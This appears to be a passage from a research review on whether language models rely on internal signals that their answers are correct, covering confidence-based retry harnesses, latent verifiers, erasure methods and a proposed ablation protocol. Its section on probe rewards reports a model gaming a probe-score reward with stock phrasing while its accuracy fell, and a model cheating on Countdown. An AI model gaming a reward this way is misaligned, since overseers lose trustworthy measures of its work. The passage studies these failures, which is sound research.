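The results so far mostly concern a model's verdicts on its answers, and a model could lose those verdicts and still answer well. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) gives a very clear example in a small artificial agent that is not a language model. The agent moves around a grid, sees a brief, noisy cue, and goes to one of two places to report which kind of cue it was. On half the trials, it also gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A number above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the agent is right and loses one if it is wrong. A lower number scores nothing.

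The agent has a built-in self-model, a module that receives a summary of the agent's memory and its intended action. The part that produces the confidence rating reads only from this module. Phua trained 20 agents and tested each with the self-model working and with its output set to zero. Average accuracy was 88.5 per cent with the self-model and 88.2 per cent without it. The AUROC of the confidence ratings fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50, because the agents gave almost the same rating, about 0.54, on every trial.

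The agent thus needs the self-model's signal for its reports but not for its accuracy. Its betting score depends partly on the signal. Since 0.54 counts as a bet, an agent without its self-model bets every time and, at 88.2 per cent accuracy, earns about 0.76 points per answer. It would earn 0.88 if it opted out only when its answer was wrong.

However, this result follows from how Phua wired the agent. In this experiment, Phua made the part that chooses actions bypass the self-model so that removing the self-model would leave performance intact. A confidence output whose only input is always zero can't distinguish right from wrong. The experiment therefore illustrates what a dissociation looks like, but it doesn't show that one exists in any system that wasn't built to have it. Phua also stresses that the agents are not conscious.

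### Do answering and confidence share the same components?

In language models, the two functions may be much harder to separate. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on questions that mostly required factual recall. For each model, they trained an "I know" probe to predict how many of 32 attempts at a question would be right from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. They then set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer to zero and measured how the model's accuracy and the probe's prediction changed.

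Switching off layers that affected the probe's output also tended to affect accuracy. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than if the layers had been shuffled (p < 0.05). Switching off random groups of layers gave a similar result, as did a restoration experiment in which the researchers blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and put back one hidden state at a time. The researchers conclude that the models' uncertainty comes largely from the components that retrieve the answer, not from a separate part that assesses it.

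In the single-layer test, the probe's changes explained a median of only 33 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Some of this link could reflect general damage, because removing an early or late feed-forward layer can stop a model from writing coherent language, as Teplica and colleagues note. The probe also reads the hidden state that the model uses to begin its answer, so an edit that scrambles this state is likely to disturb both the probe's reading and the answer.

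If the components do overlap this much, switching them off can't show whether a model needs its confidence signal, because accuracy would fall with the loss of recall whether or not anything used the signal. The "I know" probe is also a forecast rather than a check on a finished answer. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues fitted one direction to a similar forecast and another to the later verdict on the answer, and the two were almost exactly perpendicular. Deleting only the verdict's direction might therefore leave the forecast, and perhaps recall, largely intact.

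### Heads with more than one job

Heads that look specialised often contribute to other work. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three groups of heads, one for each of three parts of a logical deduction. Switching off all three groups reduced reasoning accuracy on synthetic problems to nearly zero, but the models kept writing in the format of a deduction. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, switching off any one group did about as much harm as switching off random heads. Switching off all three did significantly more harm, which indicates that the heads also help answer general questions.

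A model's mistakes can show that several functions have failed at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), switching off selected heads generally lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones. Some of the damaged models mixed quantities from the worked example into the question being asked. When the prompt was just an equation, they sometimes copied one of its numbers or produced a malformed number. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy might have concluded that these heads only did arithmetic, or only checked it.

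Random heads are a more useful control in some models than in others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of switching off heads assigned to particular roles in logical reasoning with that of switching off heads with no assigned role. In Qwen3, switching off the assigned heads consistently did much more damage. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so the drop is weak evidence of what the assigned heads do.

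## Can a signal the model does not use be put to use?

A correctness signal that a model does not use could still become useful in two ways. A program outside the model can read the signal and act on it, as in early stopping and the corrective messages for Gemma's sums. Further training can also lead the model to use the signal. Of the two, only training can change what an ablation would find, because it changes the model.

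### Retrying when confidence is low

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built an outside program that uses a model's reported confidence rather than its hidden states. Before solving a problem, and without doing any calculation, the model rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to know the answer. After solving the problem, it rates its confidence in the answer.

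Nine models gave both ratings on 100 problems. Higher ratings generally went with higher accuracy, but low confidence did not reliably lead to more reasoning. Claude models often reasoned for less time when they were confident, as they might if they acted on their confidence, but several open-weight models reasoned for longer when confident.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A model could respond to doubt by switching methods or checking one crucial step, neither of which has to make the reasoning longer. The second rating also comes after the reasoning, so the length may have influenced the rating rather than the reverse.

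The program, which Cao and colleagues call a harness, runs as follows:

1. The model gives its first rating, solves the problem and gives its second rating.
2. A small classifier, trained on the 100 problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer.
3. If the classifier rejects it, the model tries a different method, up to a total of four attempts. It sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning.
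4. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one without seeing the ratings.

They tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning:

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Always four attempts, then a model gives the final answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
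| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed every accuracy and calibration check, so the other models may not show the same gain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the model scored 44 per cent with one attempt, 47 per cent with the harness, and 45.7 per cent with random retrying that used the same average number of attempts. The harness beat random retrying by about one question, which is too small a difference to show that the ratings improved final accuracy, but the ratings did help to decide when to stop. The first attempts that the harness accepted were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent under random retrying.

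The ratings mostly distinguish between problems, not between attempts at the same problem. The second rating had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at one problem was only 0.048. The harness may therefore work largely by putting more effort into hard problems. Accuracy rose from 16 to 42 per cent where the first attempt had low confidence, and fell from 67 to 64 per cent where it had high confidence.

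### A verifier that reads hidden states

In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) used hidden states instead of stated confidence. Their verifier, LiLaVe, takes the hidden states of a solution's last 16 tokens at five layers, scores each of the 80 states with a set of decision trees, and averages the scores. They trained it on 1,000 problems per dataset and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives its AUROCs for three of the datasets, alongside those of the stronger of two verifiers that read text.

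| Problems | LiLaVe | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Text-reading verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| MATH500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe clearly beat the model's own confidence ratings. The text-reading verifier, a language model fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples, did about as well as LiLaVe, so much of the information LiLaVe uses is probably in the text too. LiLaVe's main advantage is that it takes far less compute to train and run.

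Piotrowski and colleagues used the score to decide which problems should get more computation. In conditional majority voting, the model writes one solution and keeps it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it writes several more and takes the most common answer. If 300 of 1,000 problems score low and each gets eight more solutions, the model writes 3,400 solutions in total, compared with 8,000 for an eight-way vote on every problem. On linear equations and a variant of GSM8K, conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary voting when the number of solutions was limited.

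They also tried conditional self-correction, in which the model revises only low-scoring solutions. Asking it to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because it spoiled many right answers. Suppose the model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, corrects a quarter of the wrong answers it reviews and spoils half of the right ones. Reviewing everything corrects 10 answers and spoils 30. If the verifier flags 32 wrong answers and 6 right ones, reviewing only those corrects 8 and spoils 3, for a net gain of 5.

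Selective correction produced large gains on linear equations and on a harder GSM8K variant, and smaller gains elsewhere. The smaller gains are weak evidence because Piotrowski and colleagues highlight the best threshold for each dataset. One of the thresholds amounts to never asking for a correction, so the highlighted result could not be worse than the starting accuracy.

### Why these gains don't show whether the model uses the signal

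Suppose two models each solve 60 problems out of 100. Model A does not use its correctness signal, while Model B uses its signal to choose which steps to recheck and would solve only 50 without it. An outside program that retries answers with a low signal score might raise both to 65. That gain would show that the signal is useful, but not whether the model already uses it. Deleting the signal would show this, because Model A would still solve 60 and Model B would drop to 50.

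Model B can still benefit because rechecking doesn't always fix a mistake. The signal may still indicate an error when the model finishes, and a fresh attempt may succeed where the recheck failed. Unlike a model working within a single trace, the program also has a classifier trained on problems with known answers and can start again without the old reasoning. In the 100-question test by Cao and colleagues, showing the model its full earlier reasoning lowered the harness's accuracy from 47 to 40 per cent, although that difference could also be due to chance.

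The absence of a gain is no more informative, as with the self-correction and probe-guided selection that Yuan and colleagues tried.

### Training a model to report and delegate

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared Llama-3.1-8B at different stages of training. It measured the model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and separately asked the model how confident it was. The two measures agreed better than chance even in the pretrained model, and their agreement improved after instruction tuning and again after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

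As described earlier, fine-tuning on decisions to answer or delegate also improved the confidence ratings. After training, the hidden states from which the model produced its rating held more information about how uncertain it was about the answer. The directions for stated confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer. The researchers conclude that training routes an existing signal into reports and decisions.

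Their interventions changed the model's confidence reports, which supports part of this account. However, the signal here is the model's certainty rather than the correctness of its answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer and reports that certainty would count as reporting its uncertainty well.

A model might also learn to delegate questions that look hard without using its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a delegation game designed to discourage this. Transfer from delegation to confidence ratings doesn't rule out this strategy, because the same surface cues could help with both tasks.

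*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after fine-tuning. The first figure is based on the models' stated ratings and the second on a linear probe, so part of the rise may come from the change in measurement.

### Rewarding a high probe score

Training can also target the correctness signal directly, by rewarding a model for producing hidden states that a probe classifies as correct. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tested this in a Stanford course project. The work is not peer reviewed, but it applies the same intervention to the same direction before and after training, which is rare in this literature.

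Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the Countdown number puzzle by reinforcement learning, using a program that checked each answer and rewarded correct ones. After training, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be right. Steering the model along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy compared with steering it along a random direction.

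They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, also ended with a probe score of 0.99 and lower accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 solutions use a tidy, step-by-step style, and 40 of those are right. Of the other 50, only 10 are right. A probe that detects only the style has an AUROC of 0.80. If the model is rewarded for high probe scores and learns to use that style every time, all its solutions get the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.50. The probe was accurate on the model's earlier solutions, but training has changed what the model writes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

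Yeung and Ramaswamy found this pattern in their second run, where they counted stock features such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps. In the model trained on correct answers, 15 per cent of solutions had at least three of these features, and the number of features correlated with correctness at 0.32. After training on the probe's score, every solution had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

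The original correlation of 0.32 is too weak for style alone to explain an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must also have detected other things. But the model could raise its score without improving the arithmetic, and the reward did not discourage this.

They also report that the probe's direction became causal. After the first run, steering along it at the middle of three strengths gave accuracy 8.3 points higher than steering along a random direction. Most of that gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy. The probe's direction added only 1.6 points over no steering, and at the highest strength it did worse than the random one. With about 97 test cases and independent samples, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 8.3-point gap runs from −3 to +20 points. The result is suggestive at best, and steering can't show that the model needs the direction.

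Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by also checking the answer and multiplying the probe's score by the checker's. A wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of the full reward, and accuracy stayed at least as high as with the checker alone. For another reward that rose as accuracy fell, *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly recommends rewarding desirable behaviour only when the answer is correct.

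Probe rewards can also work without an exact checker. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used rewards from probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct doubtful factual claims. The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any retraction or correction. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its score just by changing its own hidden states. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead kept updating the copy that their probe read to match the latest version of the model. This may help explain the different outcomes, but the tasks, the models and the rest of the reward also differed.

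### One checkpoint's result may not hold for the next

If training can connect a signal to behaviour, then whether a model relies on that signal depends on the checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Further training could make the model start or stop relying on the signal.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe from before the reinforcement learning still scored 0.953 on the model trained with the answer checker, compared with 0.982 for a new probe. The information was therefore in much the same place in both models, but a probe may work equally well on two models whether or not they use the information in the same way.

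Training can also move the readable direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes penalising a model whenever a probe detected that it was cheating on Countdown. The original probe became less reliable in some cases, but refitted probes still scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint. Deleting the original direction from a later checkpoint could therefore leave information in place.

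The clearest example of two related models responding differently to the same direction involves backtracking, not correctness. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They ran the same reasoning traces through both models and averaged each model's hidden states from shortly before backtracking. They then subtracted the model's overall average hidden state to get a direction. The two models' directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means identical.

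Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed a representation that the base model already had. They tested only one pair of models. The direction also did not cleanly predict when the reasoning model would backtrack, so it is probably only part of the mechanism. Still, a researcher who had steered only the base model would have been wrong to assume that the direction has no effect on backtracking in the reasoning model.

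## What would a decisive ablation test look like?

Training can change whether a model relies on a correctness signal, so an ablation test should use one checkpoint throughout, and its conclusion covers only that checkpoint. The protocol below is a synthesis. It combines methods from several papers, named where each method comes in, with some untested proposals, and nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on any model:

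1. Choose the outcome and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Label the intermediate answers in the model's traces.
3. Train probes that can separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem.
4. Choose the layers and tokens to edit.
5. Erase the signal there, deleting as many directions as it takes.
6. Train new probes on the edited hidden states.
7. Have the model write its traces again with the erasure in place.
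8. Compare the results with matched controls.

The 3-million-parameter puzzle solver that Nwadike and colleagues trained would be a good first subject because a program can label every step, a marker shows every backtrack, and there are about 16,000 test problems. Repeating the test on a larger reasoning model, such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, could then show whether the result extends to ordinary mathematics.

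### Choosing the outcome

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to score. To test how ablation affects the model's control of its reasoning trace, we can measure how much more often it rechecks its wrong answers than its right ones. The overall recheck rate could stay the same even if the model no longer distinguished between them, as in the delegation example. To test how ablation affects the model's self-report, we can use the AUROC of its stated confidence, which measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

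A badly chosen outcome measure can hide a large effect. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, without writing any text. When they zeroed one of those states throughout a maze task, accuracy on individual cells changed only modestly, but the share of mazes for which the network produced a valid path fell by 32.5 percentage points. As with a wrong step in reasoning, a single wrong cell can invalidate the whole solution.

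Choosing the smallest effect that matters requires judgement, and the researcher should do it before seeing any results. The calculations later in this section use a loss of 2 percentage points.

### Labelling answers and training probes

The labels mark where the model proposes an answer and whether that answer is right. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to find the proposals and compared its choices with their own annotations. Its precision was 0.89, so about one in nine of the sentences it picked was not a proposal. They also checked by hand that it had always found the last proposal in a trace.

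Errors in the second part are more dangerous. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that rough correctness labels can create a probe signal where there is none, and that the false signal persists in tests on new data. For instance, a program that compares strings would mark 0.5 as wrong if the answer key has 1/2, and a probe trained on those labels could score well by detecting decimals. The same paper found that ten simple features of the visible answer could match or beat hidden-state probes, so the researcher needs a text baseline even when the labels are exact.

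The probes must then pass the difficulty control. Cheng and colleagues kept all the proposals from one trace in the same data split. When probing for correctness, the researcher should keep all the traces for one problem together, because they share a right answer that a probe could memorise. Long traces also contain more proposals than short ones, so the researcher should weight each trace equally.

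The probe's training data should include cases where correctness disagrees with properties that might be mistaken for it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* proposes this remedy for probes that could be detecting either of two labels. Here the useful cases are confident wrong answers, hesitant right ones, failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones. A probe trained without them might detect confidence or ease instead, and its score on similar data would not reveal the mistake.

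### Traps in choosing what to edit

The probe and the edit must use the same set of numbers, and software can make this hard. Jiang found that a Mamba layer returns its own output separately from the running sum it received. A researcher who reads only the running sum gets a vector that differs from the true hidden state by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the model and by more than 90 per cent at either end. In Pythia models, a common library returns the last hidden state after a final rescaling, but an edit to the last layer acts before that rescaling. Neither mistake produces an error message. A researcher can catch them by writing an unedited hidden state back into the model and checking that the output stays exactly the same, then writing an edited one and confirming that the original probe detects the change.

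A second trap comes from standardisation. Researchers often divide each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation before they train a probe, so they have to convert the weights back:

w_raw = w_standardised / σ

Here σ is the list of standard deviations, and the division is entry by entry. Dividing by σ gives large weights to numbers that hardly vary. For example, if the probe gives a weight of 1 to each of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 0.01, the raw weights are 0.1 and 100, so the direction points almost entirely along the second number. The variance of the hidden states along this direction is about 0.0002, compared with an average of 50 along a random direction. Deleting this direction changes almost nothing, whether or not the model uses the information.

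This happened in one of Jiang's models, Mamba-130M, on the parity task. The hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 per cent, although the larger erasure described earlier removed most of the model's above-chance accuracy. Jiang therefore disregards any single-direction result unless the variance along the direction is at least three times that along a random one. The difference between two class averages is already in raw units, so it needs no conversion.

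The choice of layer can also be arbitrary. On the bracket task, several layers of Jiang's small models tied for the best probe accuracy. In one four-layer Mamba, the software picked the third layer in some training runs and the fourth in others. Deleting the direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14 per cent in one of those layers and had no effect in the other, so the average seemed to reflect variation between models when it came from how the software broke ties. Jiang's rule is to take the shallowest layer within 0.5 percentage points of the best score.

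For a necessity test, it is better to treat that layer as a starting point, because later layers may also read the signal. It is safer to erase the signal at every layer, starting with the first one where it is readable.

The test needs to define token positions in a way that still works when the prompt format changes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that "the third token from the end" can fall on different kinds of token in two models, because each wraps its prompts in its own markers. A definition such as "the first token after an intermediate answer" avoids this problem. The step at which the ablation happens also matters. In Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku experiments, zeroing the main state at the first of 16 steps lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 points, while zeroing it at the last step lowered it by 26.

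### Keeping the signal from coming back

Rodrigues and Kang also carried out a small part of this protocol. Their probes predicted with about 83 per cent accuracy whether the network had filled a Sudoku cell correctly. Deleting the probes' directions did about as much harm as deleting random ones. They compared results with and without the deletion on each puzzle and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the puzzles, which is good practice. But each deletion removed only a probe's own direction, so information about correctness may well have survived. Zeroing the whole state at every step, by contrast, lowered the score by 19.3 points.

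A fuller erasure has to cover several layers. But an edit at layer 10 changes what layer 11 receives, so an eraser fitted to layer 11's original hidden states may no longer work. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the least-squares erasure formula, solves this by fitting the erasers one at a time. The researcher fits the first, runs the model with it switched on, fits the second to the resulting hidden states, and continues to the last layer.

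The edit should also preserve the average hidden state:

h′ = μ + P(h − μ)

Here μ is the average and P removes the chosen directions. Using the average avoids the general shift towards doubt or confidence that setting the signal to zero could cause.

After fitting the erasers, the researcher trains new probes on the edited layers and the layers after them, at every token up to the point where the model selects its next step. These probes should include a small nonlinear one. The researcher should estimate chance performance by shuffling labels within each problem.

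The model can also recover the signal from its own text. If it writes "that can't be right", a probe on the next sentence will detect the wrong answer from those words, so the refit check should cover tokens that come before any such verdict. The model might also compensate for the lost signal by working through 327 + 471 again in writing. If accuracy held up only because the model wrote out more checks, the internal signal would be unnecessary only for a model with room to write them. The researcher should count these written checks and repeat the test with a tighter length limit.

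The researcher can also use the model itself as a probe by asking it, after each answer, whether the answer is right. This is done in a separate copy of the run, with the erasure still in place. Kumaran and colleagues' d′ measures how well the replies distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A d′ near zero would be good evidence that no usable copy of the correctness signal remains, since the model's later layers can use information that a linear probe can't detect. A higher d′ would be ambiguous, because the model might have judged the answer afresh from the text.

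### Erasing correctness without erasing the answer

The hardest part is removing the signal that an answer is wrong without removing anything else the model needs to solve the problem. Even if the researcher does everything described so far, accuracy could fall because the erasure damaged the model's information about the answer itself or about how hard the problem is.

Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but it can make it harder to distinguish a signal of correctness from a representation of the answer itself. In 20 attempts at the lunch problem, where the answer is $155, every right attempt contains 155 and every wrong one contains something else. A probe trained on that problem alone could learn to recognise 155 instead of correctness. The training set therefore needs many problems with varied answers, and in multiple-choice tests each option should be right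 equally often.

A stricter design uses each number as both a right and a wrong answer. For example, 798 is right for 327 + 471 and wrong for 327 + 461. If each number is right as often as it is wrong, a direction that represents only the number can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers would have to plant most of the wrong answers in such a set, and a model may represent a planted mistake differently from its own. So the probe must also work on the model's own mistakes before researchers delete the directions it found.

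The erasure method matters too, because some methods delete much more than they need to. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* compares three methods for removing each word's grammatical role from BERT, whose word-prediction accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any edit:

| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
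|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean Projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Random deletions damaged BERT even more than the iterative method did, so the iterative result isn't good evidence that BERT needs grammatical roles to work. The other two methods give evidence of a smaller but more believable loss. Correctness has only two classes, so Mean Projection and LEACE each delete a single direction per layer. The researcher should start with one of them and delete more directions only if the refit check fails.

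Even one direction can overlap with the answer. To measure the overlap, the researcher trains a second probe to read the intermediate answer, or its first digit, and calculates how much of that probe's direction lies inside the erased subspace:

overlap = (u₁ · v)² + (u₂ · v)² + … + (uₖ · v)²

Here v is the answer probe's direction, and u₁ to uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the erased subspace. For a random v, the expected overlap is k divided by the size of the hidden state, or about 2.4 per cent for 100 directions out of 4,096, so an overlap of 30 per cent would be a clear warning.

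*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes SPLICE, a method that could reduce this damage. It removes every linear trace of one property while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and a second property. Suppose correctness shifts a two-number hidden state along (1, 0), and the answer independently shifts it along (1, 1). Ordinary projection sets the first number to zero, which turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). A later layer that adds the two numbers would then get 1 instead of 2. SPLICE replaces (a, b) with (b, b), which removes the correctness shift (1, 0) and leaves the answer shift (1, 1) unchanged.

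SPLICE can't separate the two properties if they shift the hidden state in the same direction. The paper also leaves open whether preserving the covariance is enough to preserve performance on the second task. Still, SPLICE seems well suited to this problem, where the properties to preserve would be the digits of the answer and the model's success rate on other attempts.

Starting the erasure at the first token after an intermediate answer also prevents it from affecting how the model calculated that answer. The answer is already in the text by then, so later tokens can attend to it. Lee and colleagues used similar timing when they switched off heads only as the model was about to write a verdict. But if the erasure continues, it will also affect the model's next attempt. Stopping it as soon as the model decides whether to recheck avoids this, but the signal may then return. Running both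 versions would show how much the stopping point matters.

In some tasks, no method can separate a model's signal that an answer is wrong from the knowledge it needs to correct that answer. If a model catches errors in sums through the digit mismatch that Sun and colleagues' detectors used, it relies on its knowledge of the correct digit both to detect a mistake and to correct it.

Search puzzles avoid this difficulty. A model that reaches 46 when the target is 28 can detect the failure without having found a combination that works. Factoring a large number is similar, because multiplying two candidate factors can show that they are wrong without revealing the right ones. A loss of accuracy on such tasks is therefore much easier to interpret than a loss on sums.

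### Is the damage specific?

Two checks can show whether the erasure removed too much. Newly trained probes should recover the intermediate answer and the problem's difficulty about as well as before, and the model should predict ordinary text about as well as before. *LEACE* measured prediction error after erasing part-of-speech information at every layer. The models' error rose from between 0.62 and 0.90 to between 1.73 and 3.57, while random erasures never raised it above 0.99. That rise makes sense because parts of speech help to predict almost every word. Few words in ordinary text depend on whether a sum is right, so a similar rise after erasing correctness would point to general damage.

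The choice of controls matters just as much. Jiang uses random subspaces of the same size, as well as random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. For a correctness test, it would also help to repeat the entire erasure procedure with labels shuffled within each problem, since these controls would differ from the real erasure only in what the labels mean.

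A further control is to erase a property that a probe can decode equally well but that the model has no obvious reason to need, such as whether a word problem is about a man or a woman. This should harm reasoning less than erasing the correctness signal does. If it does as much harm, the model is probably sensitive to the loss of any well-represented feature.

The last control is to put the erased information back. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports that BERT's accuracy was originally 94 per cent. When the researchers erased the grammatical roles and then gave BERT the true ones, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent with Mean Projection, but only to 87 per cent with the iterative method. The shortfall suggests that the iterative method had also deleted other information. The recovery to slightly above 94 per cent suggests that true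 labels can also give a model information it didn't originally have.

In a reasoning model, the researcher could restore a single bit of what the erasure removed, which is whether the answer is probably right or probably wrong. Restoring the whole deleted component would prove nothing, since it would bring back everything that was erased. Before each deletion, the original probe would classify the answer, and the researcher would then add back the average deleted component for that class. If accuracy recovers, but doesn't recover when the bits are shuffled, then the loss came from removing the judgement of correctness and not from removing the answer's digits. Using the probe's classification instead of the true label avoids giving the model information about mistakes it had missed.

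If the model needs the signal for checking its work, most of the harm should fall on traces whose first answer was wrong. A right first answer can survive without any checking. To test this, the researcher cuts unedited traces at the first intermediate answer and has the model continue from there, once with the erasure and once without. Both runs then share the same first answer. Here is how 1,000 such traces might turn out:

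| Run | Right first answers spoiled (of 700) | Wrong first answers fixed (of 300) | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35 | 60 | 725 |
| Model loses its correctness signal | 35 | 24 | 689 |
| Model suffers general damage | 63 | 51 | 688 |

The totals are almost identical, but in the second row the whole loss comes from mistakes the model no longer fixes, while in the third row three-quarters of it comes from right answers the model changes to wrong ones. Wrong first answers are more common on hard problems, so losing information about difficulty could produce the same pattern as the second row. Restricting the comparison to problems with both right and wrong first answers would help rule that out.

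Two mistakes in regenerating the traces could make the edit seem to harm reasoning when it doesn't. The first is to choose problems because the unedited model solved them, since any new run can then only do worse, even without an edit. The researcher should instead use a separate set of runs to choose the problems, then run both conditions afresh. The second mistake is to ignore traces that never finish. A model that can't detect when its answer is correct may keep generating until it reaches the length limit, so the researcher should count unfinished traces separately from wrong answers.

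### How many problems does the test need?

Each problem gives a pair of results, one from each run. Let b be the share of answers that turn from right to wrong, and c the share that turn from wrong to right. The loss is b − c, and with n problems its standard error is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If 6 per cent of answers turn wrong and 4 per cent turn right, the loss is 2 points. At 500 problems, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a 95 per cent interval would run from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. A test of this size would detect a true loss of 2 points only about 29 per cent of the time. The number of problems needed for an 80 per cent chance, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is

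n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

which comes to about 1,950. AIME, with 30 problems a year, is much too small.

Nwadike and colleagues tested each steering setting on 256 or 512 problems to decide whether to run it on all 16,000. That makes sense when looking for a large improvement, but a test on 256 problems would miss a 2-point loss about five times in six, assuming the same rates of change and a 5 per cent threshold. A pilot of that size is more useful for estimating b and c.

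Failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none. To call the signal decorative for accuracy, the researcher must show that any difference is smaller than 2 points in either direction. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests, which succeeds if a 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. If the erasure has no true effect and 5 per cent of answers flip each way, an 80 per cent chance of success takes

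n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.10 / 0.02²

or about 2,140 problems.

Flips of that size can happen with no edit, because models usually sample their words at random. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem in a fifth of the set, and always or never solves the rest. Two unedited runs would then disagree on 10 per cent of problems, 5 per cent each way. Cheng and colleagues sampled four traces per problem. Averaging over four in each condition would cut this noise to a quarter, so about 535 problems would be enough, although the total number of traces would stay the same. The number of problems needed would fall by less if the erasure affected some problems much more than others.

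In Cheng and colleagues' models, only 11 to 16 per cent of traces contained more than one distinct answer, so losing revisions could lower accuracy by at most 11 to 16 points. The real limit is lower because some revisions replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. In the 1,000-trace example, the model corrected 60 wrong answers, so losing every correction would lower accuracy by 6 points, and a 2-point drop would be a third of that. These limits don't apply to errors that the model corrects before it proposes any answer.

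The main comparison should be between the erased run and the control runs. Jiang's p-value for such comparisons is

p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random controls and m is how many of them did at least as much harm as the real erasure. Jiang used 500 controls, but on long traces that would mean almost a million runs for 1,950 problems. Nineteen controls are the fewest that can give p = 0.05, and they need about 37,000 runs. If the researcher tests accuracy, control and report together, Holm's correction, which Jiang also used, requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05.

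### What each result would mean

In the table, "at chance" means that new linear and nonlinear probes do no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. "Down" means a larger loss than in the matched controls, and "not down" means that the test has established equivalence within 2 points. If the test establishes neither, it needs to be run on more problems.

| New probes | Accuracy | Control or report | Conclusion |
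|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Down | Changed or unchanged | The model relied on the deleted directions. Whether it needs the signal is unknown. |
| Above chance | Not down | Changed | The deleted directions affect checking or stated confidence. The surviving signal may be protecting accuracy. |
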